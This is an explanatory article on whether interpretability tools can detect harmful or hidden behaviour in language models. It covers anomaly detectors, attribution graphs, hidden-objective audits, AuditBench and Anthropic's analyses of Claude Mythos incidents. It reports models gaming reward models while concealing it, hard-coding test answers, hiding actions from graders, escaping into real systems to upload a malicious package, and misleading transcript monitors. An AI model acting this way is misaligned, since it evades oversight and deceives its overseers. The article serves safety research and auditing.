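The best evidence for reading attention heads comes from Kawasaki and Lee, who also trained a classifier on last-layer activations. On new examples from the same dataset, this classifier did about as well as the weighted heads. On other datasets, its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the weighted heads and 0.75 for the original method. They suggest that attention scores carry less information about particular words and involve fewer numbers, so a classifier trained on them is less likely to learn accidental details of its training data. This advantage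 doesn't depend on knowing what the heads do.

### An unusual process isn't necessarily harmful

An alert from an anomaly detector means only that the model processed an input differently from the trusted ones. In the quirky models, Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance identified Bob's questions slightly better when his answer agreed with Alice's (AUROC 0.83) than when it didn't (0.79). An operator who took each alert as evidence of a wrong answer would therefore often be mistaken, even when the processing was unusual.

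Inputs can also look unusual for harmless reasons. In one of the quirky tasks, the model judges whether a city's population exceeds a given number, and the harder questions concern smaller places. EleutherAI found that Alice's hard questions produced clearly different activations from her easy ones, possibly because the model was representing the size of the city. A question about an obscure town might therefore set off an alert.

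Keenan and colleagues used an image-recognition model with a backdoor to measure how much harmful examples in the trusted set weaken detection. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A detector may also miss harmful behaviour that relies on ordinary processing, such as when a model answers a dangerous question the same way it answers a harmless one.

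### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag at most about one harmless request in 111,000.

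Most of the detectors described here are less accurate than the one in this example. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of harmful requests with a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.995. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about five of the 10 harmful requests, and one with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch about two.

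A second check could reduce the alerts to a number people could review by hand. At 12 seconds per request, running the influence method on the flagged requests would take about 33 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 139 days for the full million. If this check also caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about eight true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a harmless request unusual enough to trigger one detector may well trigger the other.

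## Have audits of whole models found hidden behaviour by looking inside?

An audit examines a whole model for undesired or hidden behaviour, whereas an anomaly detector checks one answer at a time. The auditor usually doesn't know what the behaviour might be, so they can't just measure a motif that researchers already understand. In published tests, tools that read a model's internals have given auditors some help in finding planted behaviours, but better ways of questioning the model have often worked at least as well.

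### From heads to features

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for such a search because many of them do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from features instead. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs. It reads the residual stream at each layer, turns it into a long list of features, and uses the few active ones to predict what the MLPs will write:

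a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the feature activations at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output in its own layer and in every later one. These cross-layer contributions make the circuits much simpler, but they can also make a long chain of steps look short.

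Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the predicted and the real MLP outputs, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

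influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph maps these influences from the prompt's tokens to one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California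 ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Such interventions are necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer through different computations from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers after the intervention, but much less well many layers after it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of the failures would matter to an auditor. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the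 refusal came from.

### Why the graphs missed induction

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the QK circuit, so a graph contains the information that a head moved but not the reason it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with induction, using this prompt:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't connect that "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, and that "Aunt" makes "Sally" the right token to copy. The 2021 framework could explain that step in a two-layer model, so the researchers acknowledge that the newer method might be a regression here. They found many prompts on which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

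Lindsey and colleagues also tried to catch the model reasoning dishonestly by giving it a hard calculation along with a user's suggested answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to invent a matching intermediate step. The same gap weakened this attempt, because the graph couldn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. They wrote the residual stream's vectors as sums of features and multiplied out the attention score. If the current position has features u_i with activations a_i, and an earlier position has features v_j with activations b_j, then

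score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, a score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers inspect the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction circuit on the Aunt Sally prompt, but the matching depends on more than identical tokens. The copying heads favour names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The heads that act as previous-token heads respond to a first name paired with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr". Kamath and colleagues haven't yet examined how much position contributes.

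To test this account, they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the most important heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that those other heads normally compensate. An auditor who scored only the strongest few induction heads could therefore misjudge how robust the behaviour is.

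The method explains the score at one position, but attention also depends on the scores at competing positions, and researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead uses ACC++, a method that needs only a single run of the model, and no replacement model, to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

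### A model with a hidden goal

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created a model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the documents but left out of this further training, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to produce.

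Lindsey and colleagues traced how this goal affected the model's answers. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only during discussion of the invented study. When they presented 100 short questions and statements as a conversation with an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features followed the same pattern less consistently.

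Suppressing these features made the biased behaviour much rarer:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after listing law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after listing law schools | 56% | 0% |

In a fourth, less clear example, the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, and suppressing the features changed its answer to "vegetables". But in the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features, because training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Someone who relied on the intervention alone would have concluded that the hidden goal explained the answer.

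Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the goal was, so their study doesn't show that attribution graphs could have uncovered it. Marks and colleagues had tested whether auditors could find the goal, using four teams who didn't know how the model had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data.

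Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite this result in favour of interpretability. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. Sparse autoencoders also only identify features, without tracing the circuits that connect them.

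### AuditBench's 56 models

Auditing a single model can't show which tools work in general, and a team can't repeat a blind audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then had a language model audit each version.

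The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The weaker one trained them on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining these methods gave four models for each of 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The table shows the best and worst results alongside those for chat alone.

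| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
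| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were no better than chat alone when the investigator had to write its own prompts, so the investigator's skill at using a tool mattered as much as the tool itself.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push the model's answers in some direction. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The other white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer into logits), activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and a second kind of steering. None of the tools was a circuit method, so *AuditBench* doesn't show whether attribution graphs would help.

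White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker form of concealment. On these, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. The model in the blind audit had also learned about its goal from documents, so it may have been unusually well suited to internal tools.

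Sparse autoencoders did help to find one behaviour, scepticism about regulating AI. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The tools that read activations used 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour reserved for particular users.

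The investigator also missed evidence that the tools had found. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour produced by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training.

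### What laboratories' own checks have added

Developers have the weights of their own models, and usually an earlier version for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, starting with the features whose activity had changed most.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of misconduct that a model's text doesn't reveal. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from the system grading it but left this out of its written reasoning, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's tools also showed that features related to concealment and manipulation were active while the model was breaking rules.

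In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5, a later model, could behave. The model caused one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and in its written reasoning it kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

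Anthropic also checked whether the model's activations matched what it wrote. One tool described activations in words, and another measured how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. The model called its surroundings simulated during 234 actions. For 44 of those actions, the first tool produced a description of the surroundings as real. The second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty in passages about a simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of token positions against 8.2%).

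Anthropic calls this evidence "weakly suggestive", partly because the first tool's output is sometimes made up. For example, its description of one answer as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the answer, which did argue for continuing.

Experiments on the model's behaviour gave clearer results. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of actions. In another test, Anthropic edited the record to strengthen the evidence that the system was real. At one key point, this raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

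Internal checks might still be useful when a model's written reasoning misleads a monitor. Anthropic found that its new transcript monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might avoid this mistake, but its usefulness would depend on how often the same "this is real" signal appears during simulations.

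Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which is another reason to look inside models.

Internal checks can also show how far to trust behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation. In 43% of them, the internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong writer cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The results would look too good if the model behaved better when it recognised a test, or too bad if it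 took more risks because it assumed nothing was real.

### Can anyone prove that a hidden goal is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws now ask for evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. If a model hides a goal perfectly during testing, it produces the same record as a model without one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the tests would expose 80% of such models and never wrongly accuse a normal one, a clean result lowers the chance to

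(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

If the model hides its goal perfectly, the chance stays at 10%. The auditor doesn't know which case applies. In *AuditBench*, where the researchers had planted the models' faults, the average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

But looking inside a model can't prove that it has no hidden behaviour either. An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt, leaves part of the computation in error nodes, and may lack a feature for the goal in question. Seth and Sankarapu accept that mechanistic interpretability isn't mature enough to settle the matter alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds it unclear whether current internal methods are even suitable for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

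Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a trial that would build on the access some developers already voluntarily give outside testers, adding evidence from inside the model. The trial would use linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training, none of which requires a complete account of a circuit. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But such probes learn from examples, so they may miss a form of deception nobody has anticipated.

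Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other policies and found a mismatch between the safety claims these policies call for and the access that independent testers have. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but sets no standard for an adequate explanation. On their reading, a picture of the model's attention could be enough. As with induction heads, such a picture might not show why the model attended where it did. They also point out that California's SB-53 kept the earlier SB-1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement for an outside safety assessment.

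Anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open-weight model. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, outside groups have built attribution graphs for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and reproduced many of the original findings, though parts of the graphs remain uninterpretable. An auditor who has only the weights lacks the training data and a trusted earlier version, either of which can make a hidden change much easier to find.

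With a closed model, the developer decides who may look inside. After the security incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Outsiders can check Anthropic's account of what the model wrote and did against that transcript, but to repeat the analysis of the model's activations, they would need the weights, or Anthropic would have to run the tests for them.
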